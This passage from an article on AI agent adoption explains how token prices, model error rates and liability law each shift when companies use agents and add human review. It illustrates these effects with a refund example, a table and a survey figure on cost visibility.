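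Cost and reliability are harder to rule out, because they affect almost every company at once. The refund example suggests how to recognise them. If a fall in token prices raises the saving per task from $10 to $11, the company keeps the agent until an error costs $7,000 instead of $6,000, but it still adds a reviewer once an error costs $444. If a better model halves the error rate, both limits double, to about $890 and $12,000. Lighter liability reduces the cost of each error, but only in work the law covers, and it leaves both limits unchanged.

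| What changes | Number of tasks given to agents | Share of work without review | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens become cheaper | Rises | Hardly changes | Everywhere, most where agents use many tokens |
| Models make fewer errors | Rises | Rises | Wherever the model improves |
| A rule becomes lighter | Rises | Rises | Only in work the rule covers |

A company's records could show what was limiting its use of agents. If it uses agents for more tasks whenever prices fall, and reviews the same share of their work, cost was holding it back. If its use doesn't change after a price cut or a better model, but agents spread through its lending department within months of a change in lending law, the law was probably the obstacle.

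Developers often release a better model and change its price on the same day, which makes the first two rows hard to tell apart. The two are easier to separate when a developer cuts the price of an existing model or releases a new one at the old price. Companies that use agents also have to notice the change. In KPMG's spring survey, only 26% of companies could see in real time what their AI systems cost to run, so a manager may go on rationing an agent months after it has become cheap.
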